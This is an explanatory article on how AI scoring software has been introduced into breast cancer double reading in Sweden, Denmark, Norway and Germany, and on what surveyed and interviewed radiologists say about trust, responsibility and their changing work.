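# How breast radiologists in AI-supported screening programs describe their changed role

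## How double reading works and where AI has entered it

Breast cancer screening uses X-ray images of the breasts (mammograms) to find cancers in women without symptoms, while the cancers are small and easier to treat. Public programs in Sweden, Denmark, Norway and Germany invite women about every two years, at ages 40 to 74 in Sweden and mainly 50 to 69 in the other three countries. Breast radiologists, physicians who specialise in these images, judge whether each exam looks normal. Almost all exams do. In Norway in 2024, screening found cancer in 0.63% of the women who attended (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026, *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading*).

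Radiologists differ in accuracy, and any of them can miss one of those six. Most organised programs in Europe therefore use double reading, in which two radiologists assess each exam independently. This takes a lot of specialists' time, and the field is short of them. Since 2021, programs and trials in all four countries have introduced artificial intelligence (AI) to help. These systems are neural networks, trained on large collections of mammograms, that give each exam an AI score, a number for how suspicious it is.

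Screening programs use AI in different ways. In the Danish capital region, only one radiologist reads each exam with a low AI score. In a large German study, two radiologists still read every exam, and the software added labels and alerts. How radiologists can describe their changed role depends on which of these arrangements they worked in, and on whether they had worked with AI at all before being interviewed.

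### One mammogram, two radiologists

Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm screens about 350 women a day. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) describe its routine, which follows the Swedish national guidelines, in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*. A radiographer takes four images, two views of each breast. The exam then joins a queue, and the next available radiologist opens it and records it as normal or abnormal. A second radiologist, not deliberately paired with the first, later does the same without seeing the first radiologist's assessment.

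If both readers judge the exam normal, the hospital writes to tell the woman so. If either reader sees a sign that raises suspicion of cancer, that reader flags the exam, and it goes to a consensus discussion. There, two radiologists look at the images together and decide whether to recall the woman for more imaging, such as ultrasound or special mammographic views. If suspicion remains after that, she has a biopsy, and a pathologist makes the diagnosis.

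Two radiologists must agree that an exam is normal, and they do so without speaking to each other. A recall also requires two radiologists, who discuss the exam and decide together. One radiologist alone can only put an exam on the list for discussion. Two radiologists therefore share responsibility for a missed cancer, though they may not know that they read the same exam. Those responsible for a recall have reviewed the exam together.

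The other countries follow the same outline with local differences. Norwegian radiologists score each breast from 1 (negative) to 5 (high suspicion of malignancy), and a score of 2 or more from either reader sends the exam to consensus. This threshold is low, since 2 means "probably benign". Hovda and colleagues report that in 2024, of every thousand women screened in Norway, about 72 had an exam that went to consensus, 32 were recalled for further examination and six turned out to have cancer. More than half of the consensus discussions therefore ended without a recall.

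In Germany, the two initial readers discuss the exam with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which other colleagues may join (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). A radiologist who flagged an exam can therefore explain why to a colleague who read it as normal. In Stockholm, the two radiologists in the discussion need not be the two who read the exam, so the one who flagged it may not be there to explain why.

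### AI as a third reader, and as one of two

The Stockholm hospital also hosted ScreenTrustCAD, a trial that added AI to double reading without changing the rest of the routine. It included 55,581 women between April 2021 and June 2022. All 11 of the hospital's breast radiologists, who had a median of 17 years' experience, took part. Two of them read each exam as before, while a program from the South Korean company Lunit analyzed it in the background. Neither radiologist could see the other's assessment or the program's.

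The program scored each image, and the highest score became the exam's score. It flagged exams that scored above 53.4. The researchers had set that threshold beforehand using older exams, at the level where one radiologist plus AI would find 2% more cancers than two radiologists. A flag from any of the three readers sent the exam to consensus, where the AI result became visible for the first time. It showed the exam's score, an outline around each suspicious area and a score for each area. Two radiologists then decided on recall, as before.

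An AI system used as a third reader, able to flag exams but not to overrule the radiologists' flags, can only add to the exams sent for consensus discussion. In the trial, 6,002 exams (10.8%) reached consensus and 1,716 women (3.1%) were called back for further examination. This design saves no reading time, and the researchers were more interested in replacing one of the two radiologists with AI. They assessed that design from the trial's records, without using it in practice, by counting only the flags of the first radiologist and the AI system and following those exams to their actual outcomes. On that count, one radiologist plus AI found at least as many cancers as two radiologists.

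The method is sound for counting cancers because every exam that either reader flagged went through consensus and, where necessary, biopsy. It is less informative about the radiologists' work, because every radiologist in ScreenTrustCAD knew that a colleague would read the same exam, and the calculation cannot show how they would read without that colleague. The trial did change the consensus discussion, where radiologists now had to judge flags that no radiologist had made.

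The hospital kept using AI after the last woman in the published analysis had attended screening. The AI was still in use as a third reader alongside two radiologists in February 2023, when Viberg Johansson, Dembrower and colleagues (2024) interviewed women there for *Women’s perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*.

### AI that sets the number of readers

Triage gives AI a larger role because the AI score determines, before any radiologist opens the exam, whether one or two radiologists will read it.

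The best-known test of triage is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a trial sponsored by Region Skåne in southern Sweden. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes it as randomised, controlled and single-blinded. Almost 106,000 women took part, and half of them had conventional double reading. MedTech Dive reported that the other half's exams were assigned to single or double reading based on a score from Transpara, a program made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of these exams went to one reader.

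MASAI also differs from the Stockholm trial in that its software marked suspicious areas on the mammogram to help radiologists interpret it, so their readings were not independent of the AI result. Radiologists still made the final decision on recall, as Jessie Gommers, first author of the trial's latest paper, explained in remarks published by the Greek news site in.gr (*AI*, 2026). That paper, published in *The Lancet* early in 2026, reported about 12% fewer interval cancers (cancers diagnosed after a normal result and before the next screening round) with AI, according to The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*. The registry entry that Decentrialz reproduces under *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* lists the trial as active but no longer recruiting.

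The Capital Region of Denmark, which includes Copenhagen, began using AI triage routinely on 18 November 2021. It had first simulated more radical designs, which Ilse Vejborg, who heads the region's screening program, describes in a lecture for Danish doctors, Vejborg (2026), *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening in Capital Region*. Her group ran the simulations on 114,421 past exams that two radiologists had already read. With AI as the only reader, the number of women recalled without having cancer rose from 2,107 to 5,825. In a mixed design, AI alone cleared the exams with the lowest scores and recalled the women with the highest, while two radiologists read the rest. This design cut false alarms by a quarter and missed only slightly more cancers than the radiologists had.

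Instead of either design, the region adopted a workflow in which a radiologist reads every exam and no score leads straight to recall. The AI program scores each suspicious area in the images, and the highest score places the exam on a scale from 1 to 100, which radiologists can see in their image viewer. If the exam falls in the low-risk group, AI counts as the first reader and one breast radiologist as the second. Because AI has already rated such an exam low-risk, any flag from the radiologist counts as a disagreement, and the exam goes on a consensus list. In Vejborg's outline of the procedure, a radiologist always makes the decision. Two radiologists read each of the remaining exams, with AI markings to help them but without seeing each other's reading.

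At first, only scores below 36 counted as low. On 3 May 2022 the region raised the limit to include the whole low-risk group, which covers more than 70% of exams. According to the lecture, the program's leaders wanted a human reader for these exams because radiologists have earlier mammograms to compare with and the AI system does not. In a single exam, a new faint shadow can look like one that has been there for ten years.

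Radiologists do not have to recall a woman because the AI gave her exam a high score. *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*, a Radiological Society of North America report on the first Danish results, shows the mammogram of a 67-year-old woman with calcium deposits in an artery. The software scored that area 85 out of 100 and gave the exam the top score of 10, so two radiologists read it. Both judged the calcification harmless, and the woman was not recalled.

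The Danish routine was still running in 2026, with a newer version of the software. It has the longest record of daily single reading among the programs described here, so its radiologists can best describe it from everyday experience.

### Normal tags and a safety net

The German study PRAIM kept double reading but changed what the readers see. It ran at 12 screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023 and included 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. The software, from the German company Vara, has one feature for the exams it rates least suspicious and another for those it rates most suspicious.

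At the low end, the AI attaches a "normal" tag to exams that look highly unsuspicious, about 60% of the total. The tag appears in the worklist before the radiologist opens the exam, and one tab presents the tagged exams one after another for quick reading. "AI-cleared" here means that AI has scored an exam as likely normal. Two radiologists still read the exam, and either can flag it.

The safety net applies at the high end, to about 1.5% of exams. The radiologist first reads the exam without any AI marking. An alert appears only if the radiologist judges the exam normal. It outlines the suspicious area, and the radiologist must either change the verdict or reject the alert. In the AI group, 3,959 exams met the conditions for an alert, and radiologists saw one in 2,233 of them. In the Stockholm trial, AI could send an exam to consensus on its own, whereas in PRAIM an alert reached consensus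 only if a radiologist accepted it. Eisemann and colleagues intended the design to curb automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's suggestion, while leaving recall decisions to the radiologists.

For each exam, radiologists could choose between the AI-supported viewer and the site's existing one, which did not show the AI's findings. In 152,970 of the 260,739 exams in the AI group, only one of the two readers had AI support. Some radiologists went through the tagged exams in the AI viewer and then switched to the existing viewer for the rest. In feedback sessions with the vendor, they gave practical reasons for this. The consensus conference runs more smoothly when all readers have used the same viewer, because annotations do not transfer well between the two, and the AI viewer for a time lacked the function that enlarges all four images at once. Because the choice of viewer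 was therefore not random, the researchers had to change their statistical analysis.

The PRAIM data come from these radiologists' first months using the software, which the researchers call a learning phase. The radiologists' behaviour may well have changed since February 2023.

### The two designs in the Norwegian trial

Norway began later, and its trial addresses what radiologists should see. *AIMS Norway*, from the Norwegian Institute of Public Health, describes two randomised sub-studies that use Transpara for triage. In AIMS 1, one radiologist reads each exam that AI scores as low-risk and two read each of the others, all without seeing the AI result. The result becomes available only in the consensus meeting, where at least two radiologists decide on recall.

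AIMS 2 relaxes both restrictions. A single radiologist reads exams with low and medium scores, and the AI result is visible from the start. Comparing the two will not isolate the effect of visibility, because the share of single readings and the hospitals also differ. But the comparison does separate reading without a colleague from reading with a reassuring score in view, which a radiologist can rely on only if it is visible. The Danish routine combines these two experiences.

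In BiotechHunter's copy of the registry record, *Artificial Intelligence in Mammography Screening in Norway*, exams with scores from 1 to 7 get single reading and those with scores from 8 to 10 get double reading. Any exam above 9.8 goes to consensus by default, a detail that the institute's page for participants leaves out. By this account, Norwegian radiologists, too, will discuss some exams that none of them has flagged.

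AIMS 1 has recruited women in western Norway since November 2024 and in central Norway since September 2025, with the north to follow. It needs about 140,000 participants, and the registry lists 30 November 2026 as the completion date for the main data collection. AIMS 2, in Oslo and neighbouring Vestre Viken, was due to start in the first half of 2026 with a target of 40,000 women.

| Program | What AI does | Radiologists who read a low-scored exam | Who decides on recall | Status |
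|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD, Stockholm | Reads every exam as a third reader; its flag alone leads to consensus | Two (one in the calculated replacement design) | Two radiologists in consensus, with the AI result in view | Inclusion ended June 2022; AI still a third reader in February 2023 |
| MASAI, southern Sweden | Triage to single or double reading; marks suspicious areas | One | Radiologists | Active, no longer recruiting; interval cancer results out in 2026 |
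| Capital Region of Denmark | Triage; first reader of low-risk exams; marks areas in the others | One | Radiologists, after consensus if the single reader flags the exam | Routine since November 2021, still running in 2026 |
| PRAIM, Germany | Normal tags and a safety net, for radiologists who choose to use them | Two | Consensus conference of the two readers and a head radiologist | Data collection ended February 2023 |
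| AIMS 1, Norway | Triage, with the AI result hidden until consensus | One | At least two radiologists in consensus | Recruiting since November 2024 |
| AIMS 2, Norway | Triage, with the AI result visible from the start | One, also for medium scores | Radiologists in consensus | Start planned for first half of 2026 |

In every row of the table, radiologists decide on recall, but the designs differ in how many radiologists must read an exam before it is called normal. Double reading required two. In Denmark, MASAI and the Norwegian trial, one is now enough if the exam has a low AI score.

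### How much reading the Danish program saved

The Danish figures show how often that happens. From November 2021 to October 2022 the region screened 58,246 women with AI, by the count that RSNA gives. Double reading would have required two readings for each exam:

58,246 × 2 = 116,492 readings.

Triage saved 38,977 of these, or 33.5%. To get from readings to exams one needs an assumption, namely that each saved reading belongs to a different exam, which one radiologist read instead of two. The workflow bears this out. A radiologist reads every exam, so no exam can lose more than one of its two readings. The number of exams with a single human reader is then also 38,977, and

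38,977 ÷ 58,246 ≈ 0.669,

or about 67%. The remaining 19,269 exams had two human readers. Altogether the radiologists made 38,977 + (2 × 19,269) = 77,515 readings, which is what remains of 116,492 after subtracting the savings.

In any triage program that keeps one radiologist on every exam, the saving in readings is roughly half the share of exams that have a single reader, and it can't exceed 50%. In MASAI, about 90% of exams had a single reader, which implies a saving of 45%, close to the 44.3% that the trial reported.

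Vejborg counts 56,894 screenings for the same period, about 1,350 fewer, but arrives at the same percentages, so the discrepancy affects the number of single-read exams but hardly their share. The 67% is an average for the periods before and after the threshold changed in May 2022. The share was lower before the change, and afterwards more than two exams in three had only one human reader. Single-read exams make up a smaller share of the radiologists' readings, because an exam with two readers counts as two readings. Over the whole period, about half of their readings (38,977 of 77,515) were of exams that no other radiologist read.

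A third fewer readings does not mean a third less work. Readings are short. The median in Norway is 25 seconds, and a discussion in consensus takes a little over two minutes and occupies two or three people. Recall is far more expensive. By Vejborg's reckoning, one diagnostic examination of a recalled woman takes as much radiologist time as 30 to 50 readings. The 38,977 saved readings were therefore worth somewhere between 780 and 1,300 such examinations, and a rise in the recall rate of 1.3 to 2.2 percentage points would have used them all up. (In the event recall fell.)

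Hovda and colleagues made a similar calculation for all of Norway, assuming that AI replaced one of the two readers for every exam. Reading screening mammograms took 6.5 person-years in 2024, only 9% of the working time at the country's breast centers, because the same radiologists also examine recalled women and patients with symptoms. Halving the reading time would free 3.3 person-years, but if recall also rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra examinations would take about 4.6 person-years. The estimate assumes one minute per reading, which is generous, so the real saving may be even smaller.

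## Questionnaires in Sweden, Norway and Germany

Researchers in Sweden and Norway sent questionnaires about AI to nearly every breast radiologist in their countries at a time when few screening programs used it outside trials. Most of those who answered had little or no experience with AI, so their answers are mainly expectations about which tasks they would hand over, whom they would hold responsible for an assessment, and what would make them trust an AI result. Accounts of daily work with AI come from interviews with radiologists in Stockholm and Denmark.

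### Who asked and who answered

Högberg, Larsson and Lång sent an online questionnaire to the 105 members of the Swedish Society of Breast Imaging, which includes the vast majority of Swedish breast radiologists. Members had a month in late 2021 to answer 45 questions. Most questions offered five answers ("to a low degree", "to a somewhat low degree", "uncertain", "to a somewhat high degree" and "to a high degree"), and respondents could add comments. *Anticipating artificial intelligence in mammography screening* (Högberg, Larsson and Lång, 2023) covers attitudes, risks and responsibility. *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening* (Högberg, Larsson and Lång, 2024) reports the answers on trust, information and expertise.

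Forty-seven members answered (44.8%). Of these, 33 had worked in breast imaging for more than ten years, and 36 read more than 5,000 screening exams a year. Most had little or no experience with AI. Twenty-two had none, 15 had little or somewhat little, and 10 described theirs as large or somewhat large. The question concerned breast radiology in general, so even those ten may have used AI mainly outside screening.

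In Norway, Martiniussen, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Norwegian radiologists’ expectations of artificial intelligence in mammographic screening*, invited all 98 radiologists who had read mammograms for the national screening program in 2021 and 2022 to take a survey. Sixty answered (61%), and 36 of them had at least ten years' experience of screen reading. Forty-nine had little or no experience with AI in health care. The Norwegian trial, AIMS, enrolled its first women more than a year after the survey appeared, so the respondents could not yet draw on experience from it.

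Some of the researchers also lead trials of AI in screening. Kristina Lång, who co-wrote both Swedish papers, is the first author of a 2023 safety analysis of the MASAI trial. Lund University lists *Anticipating Artificial Intelligence in Mammography Screening* under a project with the same name as the trial. Solveig Hofvind, the last author of the Norwegian paper, leads AIMS Norway, and her co-author Marthe Larsen is in its project group, according to the Norwegian Institute of Public Health.

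Both questionnaires were anonymous, which makes it easier to give unwelcome answers. But breast radiologists are a small group in both countries, and some may have answered more favorably, or not at all, because they knew who was asking. The researchers' interest in the trials may also have influenced which questions they asked. However, the other two researchers in Sweden work in a department of technology and society, and the papers quote many hostile comments.

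### How far the answers reach

The 47 respondents make up almost half of the Swedish society's 105 members. If they were a random sample of the members, a result of 53% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. But they chose to answer, and Högberg and colleagues suspect that people with strong opinions about AI were more likely to do so, which could push the results in either direction.

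One can at least work out how much the silent members might matter. Twenty-five respondents said that they would trust AI assessments to a high or somewhat high degree, and 58 members did not answer. If none of those 58 shared this trust, the share among all members would be

25 ÷ 105 ≈ 24%,

and if all of them did, it would be

(25 + 58) ÷ 105 ≈ 79%.

Neither extreme is likely. But it remains open whether most Swedish breast radiologists would have trusted AI in 2021.

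The Norwegian survey had a higher response rate, and one of its results passes this test. Eighty-two percent of respondents, or about 49 people, were positive about exploring AI in screen reading. Even if all 38 radiologists who did not answer were against it, half of the country's screening radiologists would still have been in favour.

The Swedish answer scale adds an ambiguity of its own. "Uncertain" stands in the middle, between "somewhat low" and "somewhat high", so a radiologist who considered a risk moderate had no other answer to choose. Some of those who ticked it may have had a clear view. It was a popular answer:

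| Question to the 47 Swedish radiologists | High or somewhat high | Uncertain | Low or somewhat low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential benefits of AI-supported screening | 37 | 6 | 4 |
| Potential risks of AI-supported screening | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| Risk of overconfidence in AI assessments | 13 | 20 | 14 |
| Risk that the training data do not represent the women screened | 11 | 24 | 12 |
| Risk that AI does worse on certain risk groups or types of case | 19 | 22 | 6 |
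| Own trust in AI assessments | 25 | 18 | 4 |
| Own competence to judge whether an AI assessment is correct | 31 | 13 | 3 |

About a third of the respondents saw considerable risks, and another third were uncertain. They agreed far more about the benefits. The many uncertain answers suggest that the survey also attracted people without firm opinions.

### Which tasks they would hand over

Of the 47 Swedish respondents, 38 were positive or somewhat positive towards AI-supported screening, and three were negative or somewhat negative. Those who had trouble finding time for screen reading tended to be more positive (the correlation was 0.37, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Of the 45 who answered the question about finding time, 33 had trouble at least sometimes. In several comments, respondents described AI as a remedy for the shortage of breast radiologists, and one looked forward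 to a second reader that never loses concentration.

The questionnaire offered five options for how radiologists would prefer to use AI. Twenty-one chose AI as a replacement for one of the two readers, 14 as an addition to double reading, six for triage and two as a stand-alone reader, while four did not want it at all. The 14 who wanted AI in addition to double reading, almost a third, preferred the arrangement of the Stockholm trial, which saves no reading time. Högberg and colleagues infer that these radiologists valued something in AI besides a lighter workload, and comments about better detection and more consistent reading support this inference.

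Only six chose triage, the design that MASAI tested in southern Sweden and that the Danish capital region introduced that same autumn. But the options overlap, because in Denmark AI sorts the exams and also replaces one of the two readers for those with low scores. Some respondents wrote that they wanted a combination of triage, replacement and help with detection. Since each person could pick only one option, those who chose another did not necessarily object to triage, and nobody knows how many would have accepted it as their second choice. De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *AI in breast screening mammography* by asking British screening readers how far they approved of each of four arrangements, from triage to the replacement of all readers.

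The Norwegian answers show a similar mix of motives. Of the 60 respondents, 42 rated less reading time as a potential benefit, and 41 expected radiologists to detect more cancers with AI as decision support.

### Whom they held responsible

Högberg and colleagues described two situations to the Swedish radiologists. In one, AI reads in addition to radiologists. In the other, AI reads alone, with at most a radiologist overseeing it. For each situation, they asked separate questions about how responsible various parties would be for the assessment, including the radiologist, the healthcare provider, the developer and the AI system. Respondents could hold more than one party responsible.

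Of the 47 respondents, 31 held the radiologist responsible to a high or somewhat high degree when AI is used in addition to radiologists, and 10 were uncertain. Only six held the radiologist responsible to that degree when AI is a stand-alone reader, and more respondents then held the healthcare provider and the developer responsible.

The researchers included the AI system among the possible answers to find out whether radiologists would attribute agency to it. Many did. Eighteen held it responsible when it worked alongside radiologists, and 23 did when it read alone. But nobody can sue or discipline a program, so this answer doesn't identify which person would be accountable to a woman whose cancer was missed. One respondent called responsibility the most difficult part, and wrote that healthcare should probably assume it but that the system and its developer ought to be accountable.

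Högberg and colleagues conclude that radiologists see responsibility shifting away from them as automation increases, and the figures support this. The researchers also infer from the low support for stand-alone AI that physicians do not want to give up responsibility. That is less certain, since radiologists might reject stand-alone AI simply because they doubt its accuracy.

At least one radiologist reads each exam in every program and trial in the four countries, so the situation with AI in addition to radiologists is the one that resembles practice. But that situation covers very different jobs, from one of two human readers in Stockholm to the only reader of a low-scored exam in Denmark. The Swedish answers therefore cannot show whether a radiologist reading alone would feel more accountable than one reading with a colleague.

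The questionnaires also do not separate a radiologist's own sense of being answerable for a decision from legal liability. The questions concerned the assessment of an exam, so respondents did not have to consider who is responsible for the decision to recall a woman.

One respondent raised a legal problem that affects daily work. A physician may dismiss an AI finding that later turns out to be a cancer, and the respondent expected radiologists to face this situation "all the time" because AI detects so many findings. When both readers miss a cancer in ordinary double reading, the record shows two normal readings. With AI, the record may also show a mark in the right place and that a radiologist saw the mark and rejected it. The safety net in the German PRAIM study produces this kind of record.

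### What they expected to happen to their profession

Of the 47 Swedish respondents, 20 thought that AI would have no impact on the role of the breast radiologist, 15 expected it to strengthen the role and 12 expected it to weaken it. Högberg and colleagues write in their discussion that most respondents expected no impact, but by their own figures 27 expected one.

Almost half of the respondents (21) believed that AI would differ substantially from earlier innovations, such as digital mammography or tomosynthesis, which shows the breast in thin layers. Seventeen were uncertain. One respondent commented that the earlier technologies were meant to improve the image, whereas radiologists delegate the assessment to AI. Only ten respondents thought that AI would make it easier to recruit new colleagues.

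The comments about working conditions are more concrete. One radiologist, evidently writing from experience, described repeatedly rechecking harmless things that the AI had marked. This was tiring, the respondent wrote, and "made the work slower and disrupted the work pace." Another feared that radiologists would have to spend time proving that obviously benign findings were benign. Both comments are about false alarms, which could use up the time that AI was supposed to save.

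The radiologist who reported the tiring experience also had doubts about what work would fill any time saved. Consultation hours with ultrasound examinations and biopsies are heavily booked with worried patients, and whole days of that would be hard. Some respondents found screen reading a welcome break from emotionally demanding work.

How much of that break would disappear depends on how much a radiologist reads. Eighteen respondents read more than 10,000 exams a year. At one minute per exam, the generous figure Hovda and colleagues used for Norway, 10,000 readings take about 167 hours, or just over four working weeks. If triage removed a third of them, as in Denmark, the radiologist would have about 56 hours a year for other work. That might allow an extra clinic every few weeks, but it would not transform the job for most people.

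Another respondent worried about losing knowledge of the "normal breast as background". Radiologists learn to spot abnormalities by seeing thousands of healthy breasts, and an AI system that handled the normal exams would reduce that practice. In Denmark, triage reduced low-scored exams from about 67% of all readings to about half. Nearly all the other exams are normal too, so Danish radiologists still see mostly healthy breasts, though somewhat fewer of the plainest ones. The loss would be much greater if AI cleared exams without a radiologist looking at them.

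Thirty-two respondents also wrote about their relationship with the women they screen. Some thought AI would increase the women's trust and better working conditions would improve the relationship. Others expected trust to fall, or AI to "lead to chaos". Several wanted radiologists to be in charge of introducing AI and checking its quality.

### What would make them trust an AI result

Of the 47 Swedish respondents, 25 would trust AI assessments of screening exams to a high or somewhat high degree, 18 were uncertain, and 4 had little trust. Högberg and colleagues did not define trust in the questionnaire, so some respondents may have been thinking of the system's average accuracy and others of relying on it for a particular woman.

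Several radiologists said that how far they could trust AI depended on the exam. If the two papers number respondents the same way, the radiologist who had found the benign marks tiring was more favourable in the second paper, saying that in their experience AI can be trusted to a somewhat high degree on easy cases, but less when the breast tissue is harder to assess. Others said that it depended on the product, and one thought that only a few systems were good enough.

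Many respondents wanted to see the system at work themselves or test it on their own clinic's images. Some wanted documents showing that it did at least as well as a radiologist and had been thoroughly tested with their own site's mammography equipment. Another demand was that the AI be able to compare an exam with the woman's earlier ones, which echoes the concern of the Danish program's leaders.

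The researchers then listed kinds of information and asked how far each would help the radiologists decide whether to trust an assessment.

| Information about the AI system | Respondents whom it would help to a high or somewhat high degree (of 47) |
|---|---|
| How it continues to learn after its introduction | 39 |
| Which training data the developers used | 36 |
| How they labelled those data, for example how they identified cancers | 35 |
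| What in the image led to the score | 35 |
| Which professions took part in the development | 32 |
| What would have to be different in the image to change the score | 28 |
| The underlying code or algorithms | 17 |

An explanation of the score is most useful when the score is high. If the software outlines a suspicious area, the radiologist can look there and agree or disagree. A low score means the software found little that was suspicious anywhere in the image, so there is no particular area to check. To verify the score, the radiologist has to read the whole exam, which is the work AI was supposed to reduce. Radiologists must therefore base their trust in AI-cleared exams mostly on the system's past results. The survey had no separate question about these exams.

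Thirty of the 47 said they would trust the system more if it learned from the radiologists' own assessments. Högberg and colleagues point out that such learning is still rare in clinical practice, presumably because a system that keeps changing is hard to reconcile with the rules on data sharing and certification.

Not everyone wanted to know more about how the AI worked. One respondent considered such details unnecessary once the authorities had approved a system. Another compared AI with magnetic resonance imaging, which radiologists use every day although few of them understand its physics and algorithms. The comparison has a weakness, because a scanner produces an image for the radiologist to interpret while the AI offers an interpretation, a difference that a colleague's comment on delegation brings out.

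Thirty-one respondents felt competent to judge whether an AI assessment was correct, although only 12 rated their knowledge of AI as high or somewhat high. These answers are compatible because judging whether a marked spot is cancer requires knowledge of mammograms, which these radiologists had read for decades. Knowledge of AI would help with other tasks, such as recognising the kinds of exam on which a system tends to fail.

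A few answers come from respondents who had used AI in screening. Sixteen of these respondents said they had received the information needed to review its accuracy only to a low or somewhat low degree, or were uncertain whether they had received it. This is more than half of the users, though the exact share is unclear. Högberg and colleagues give 53.4%, which implies about 30 users, but only 25 respondents reported any experience with AI.

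The survey could not show whether experience with AI changes trust in it. The correlation was −0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.34 to 0.25, so experienced users may trust AI somewhat more or somewhat less than others. With 47 people, a correlation must reach about 0.29 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the survey would probably have missed a modest effect. Except on the question about information, the papers combine the answers of users and non-users, so readers cannot separate out the ten radiologists with substantial experience.

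### Disagreement between AI and radiologist

Martiniussen and colleagues asked the Norwegian radiologists about possible challenges of bringing AI into screen reading. The most common answer was lack of trust in the AI system, given by 33 of 60 respondents (55%). Twenty-seven (45%) named discrepancies between radiologists and AI.

The first figure is the share of Norwegian radiologists who named lack of trust in AI as a challenge. It could include some who are happy to rely on AI themselves but have heard sceptical colleagues. It is therefore compatible with the Swedish result, where respondents were asked about their own trust and only four of 47 said it was low.

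Twenty-eight of the Norwegians (47%) also considered the risk of automation bias high. In Sweden, 13 of 47 (28%) saw a high or somewhat high risk of overconfidence, a closely related idea, but another 20 were uncertain, and the questions differed enough that the gap may mean little. In their comments, Swedish respondents mostly thought inexperienced colleagues were at risk. These answers are better evidence of how radiologists see each other than of who would be misled. Experienced readers, who wrote most of the answers, may also underestimate their own susceptibility.

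Radiologists can fear both too little trust in AI and too much. A radiologist who trusts AI too little will dismiss a correct alert, and one who trusts it too much will accept a wrong alert or skim an exam with a low score. Both cause harm when the radiologist and the AI would have disagreed and the radiologist resolves the disagreement badly.

Any benefit from AI also has to come from its disagreements with radiologists. Forty-one of the Norwegian respondents expected AI to help radiologists detect more cancers, and it can only do so by marking something that a radiologist would have missed. But it is difficult to tell the useful disagreements from the many useless ones, and the Swedish complaints about benign marks suggest that some radiologists had already grown tired of trying.

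In the opposite kind of disagreement, the radiologist sees something suspicious in an exam that AI scored as likely normal. The Swedish radiologists thought AI might do worse with dense breasts, unusual soft-tissue masses without calcification, changes after surgery, and young women with hereditary risk. They also mentioned architectural distortion, where the breast tissue looks pulled out of its normal pattern without a visible lump, and areas that have grown denser since an earlier exam. These are suspicions rather than measured failures, but they indicate where a single reader might be wary of a low score.

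A radiologist in the consensus discussion can give reasons for a flag, whereas an AI system can show an outline and a number. Neither survey examined how the discussion should weigh the AI's output against a radiologist's opinion. Martiniussen and colleagues conclude that programs should work to limit automation bias and build trust, both before and during the introduction of AI. In AIMS 1, the AI result stays hidden until consensus, so radiologists are with colleagues when they encounter any disagreement with it.

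### No German questionnaire and no second round

There seems to be no published questionnaire about AI among radiologists in the German screening program. PRAIM would have been an excellent occasion for one because its radiologists chose when to use AI. Researchers could have compared the opinions of frequent and infrequent users, and checked whether what radiologists said about trusting AI matched their choices. The closest available evidence is the feedback that some PRAIM radiologists gave the vendor.

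Brandt, Fritz and colleagues interviewed radiologists and pathologists for *Responsibly trusting artificial intelligence in medical imaging diagnostics*, a German-language study of responsibility and trust that covers medical imaging more broadly than breast screening. They suggest that product liability could shift more responsibility to developers, which is roughly what the Swedish respondent who found responsibility difficult was asking for.

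No one appears to have repeated the Swedish or Norwegian questionnaire in 2025 or 2026, so both describe opinions from before most respondents had any substantial contact with AI. The answers are good evidence of the worries that trial leaders had to address and the arrangements that radiologists said they would accept. They do not reliably predict behaviour, because a radiologist who expects to check every AI result critically cannot know how carefully she will look at the two-hundredth low-scored exam of the day.

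*What radiologists expected from AI, and what they report*, a blog post by the vendor RT Medical, describes a US survey of 215 members of the American Society of Breast Imaging. According to the post, radiologists found the gain from AI well below what they had imagined before they had it. They may misremember what they once expected, and American screening works differently from the Scandinavian programs. Still, the survey is some evidence that AI can fall short of radiologists' expectations, which is a reason not to treat the views of the 41 Norwegians who expected better detection as a forecast.

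Researchers would have to question the same radiologists before and after they begin to work with AI to measure a change of opinion. *Radiologist Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes the first half of this work in the American trial PRISM. Between September and December 2025, 119 breast radiologists at six academic centers answered a questionnaire before they started using Transpara, the program that MASAI and AIMS also use. A similar comparison could be possible in Norway, because the ten breast centers in AIMS probably employ many of the 98 radiologists whom Martiniussen and colleagues invited. The data that the Norwegian Institute of Public Health lists for AIMS include AI scores, radiologists' assessments and screening results, but no questionnaire for the radiologists.

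## Interviews with radiologists in Stockholm and Danish hospitals

Researchers in Sweden and Denmark have interviewed breast radiologists about AI in screening. The Stockholm radiologists had worked with AI for about a year and were mostly at ease with it. The Danish radiologists, whose hospitals were about to introduce AI, also expected benefits but worried about the evidence behind it and how it would change their work. Experience or workflow could explain the difference, since AI joined two human readers in Stockholm, while the Danish hospitals expected it to take over work from one of the two readers. The interviewers may also have influenced the answers.

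### Seven radiologists after a year with AI

*Humans think outside the pixels* (Engström and Viberg Johansson, 2024) reports interviews with seven breast radiologists at Capio Sankt Göran, the hospital that ran the ScreenTrustCAD trial. The interviews were semi-structured, so the interviewer had a list of topics but could follow the conversation elsewhere. The researchers then drew their themes from the answers instead of starting with a fixed set. The sample is small, but only 11 breast radiologists took part in the trial, so the study probably includes more than half of them.

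In *New study on radiologists' experiences of using AI to detect breast cancer*, Klingvall and Fernow quote Jennifer Viberg Johansson, a medical ethicist at Uppsala University, on the study's strengths and limits. She said the study was small and came from a single workplace, but the radiologists were talking about their own experience rather than a hypothetical system.

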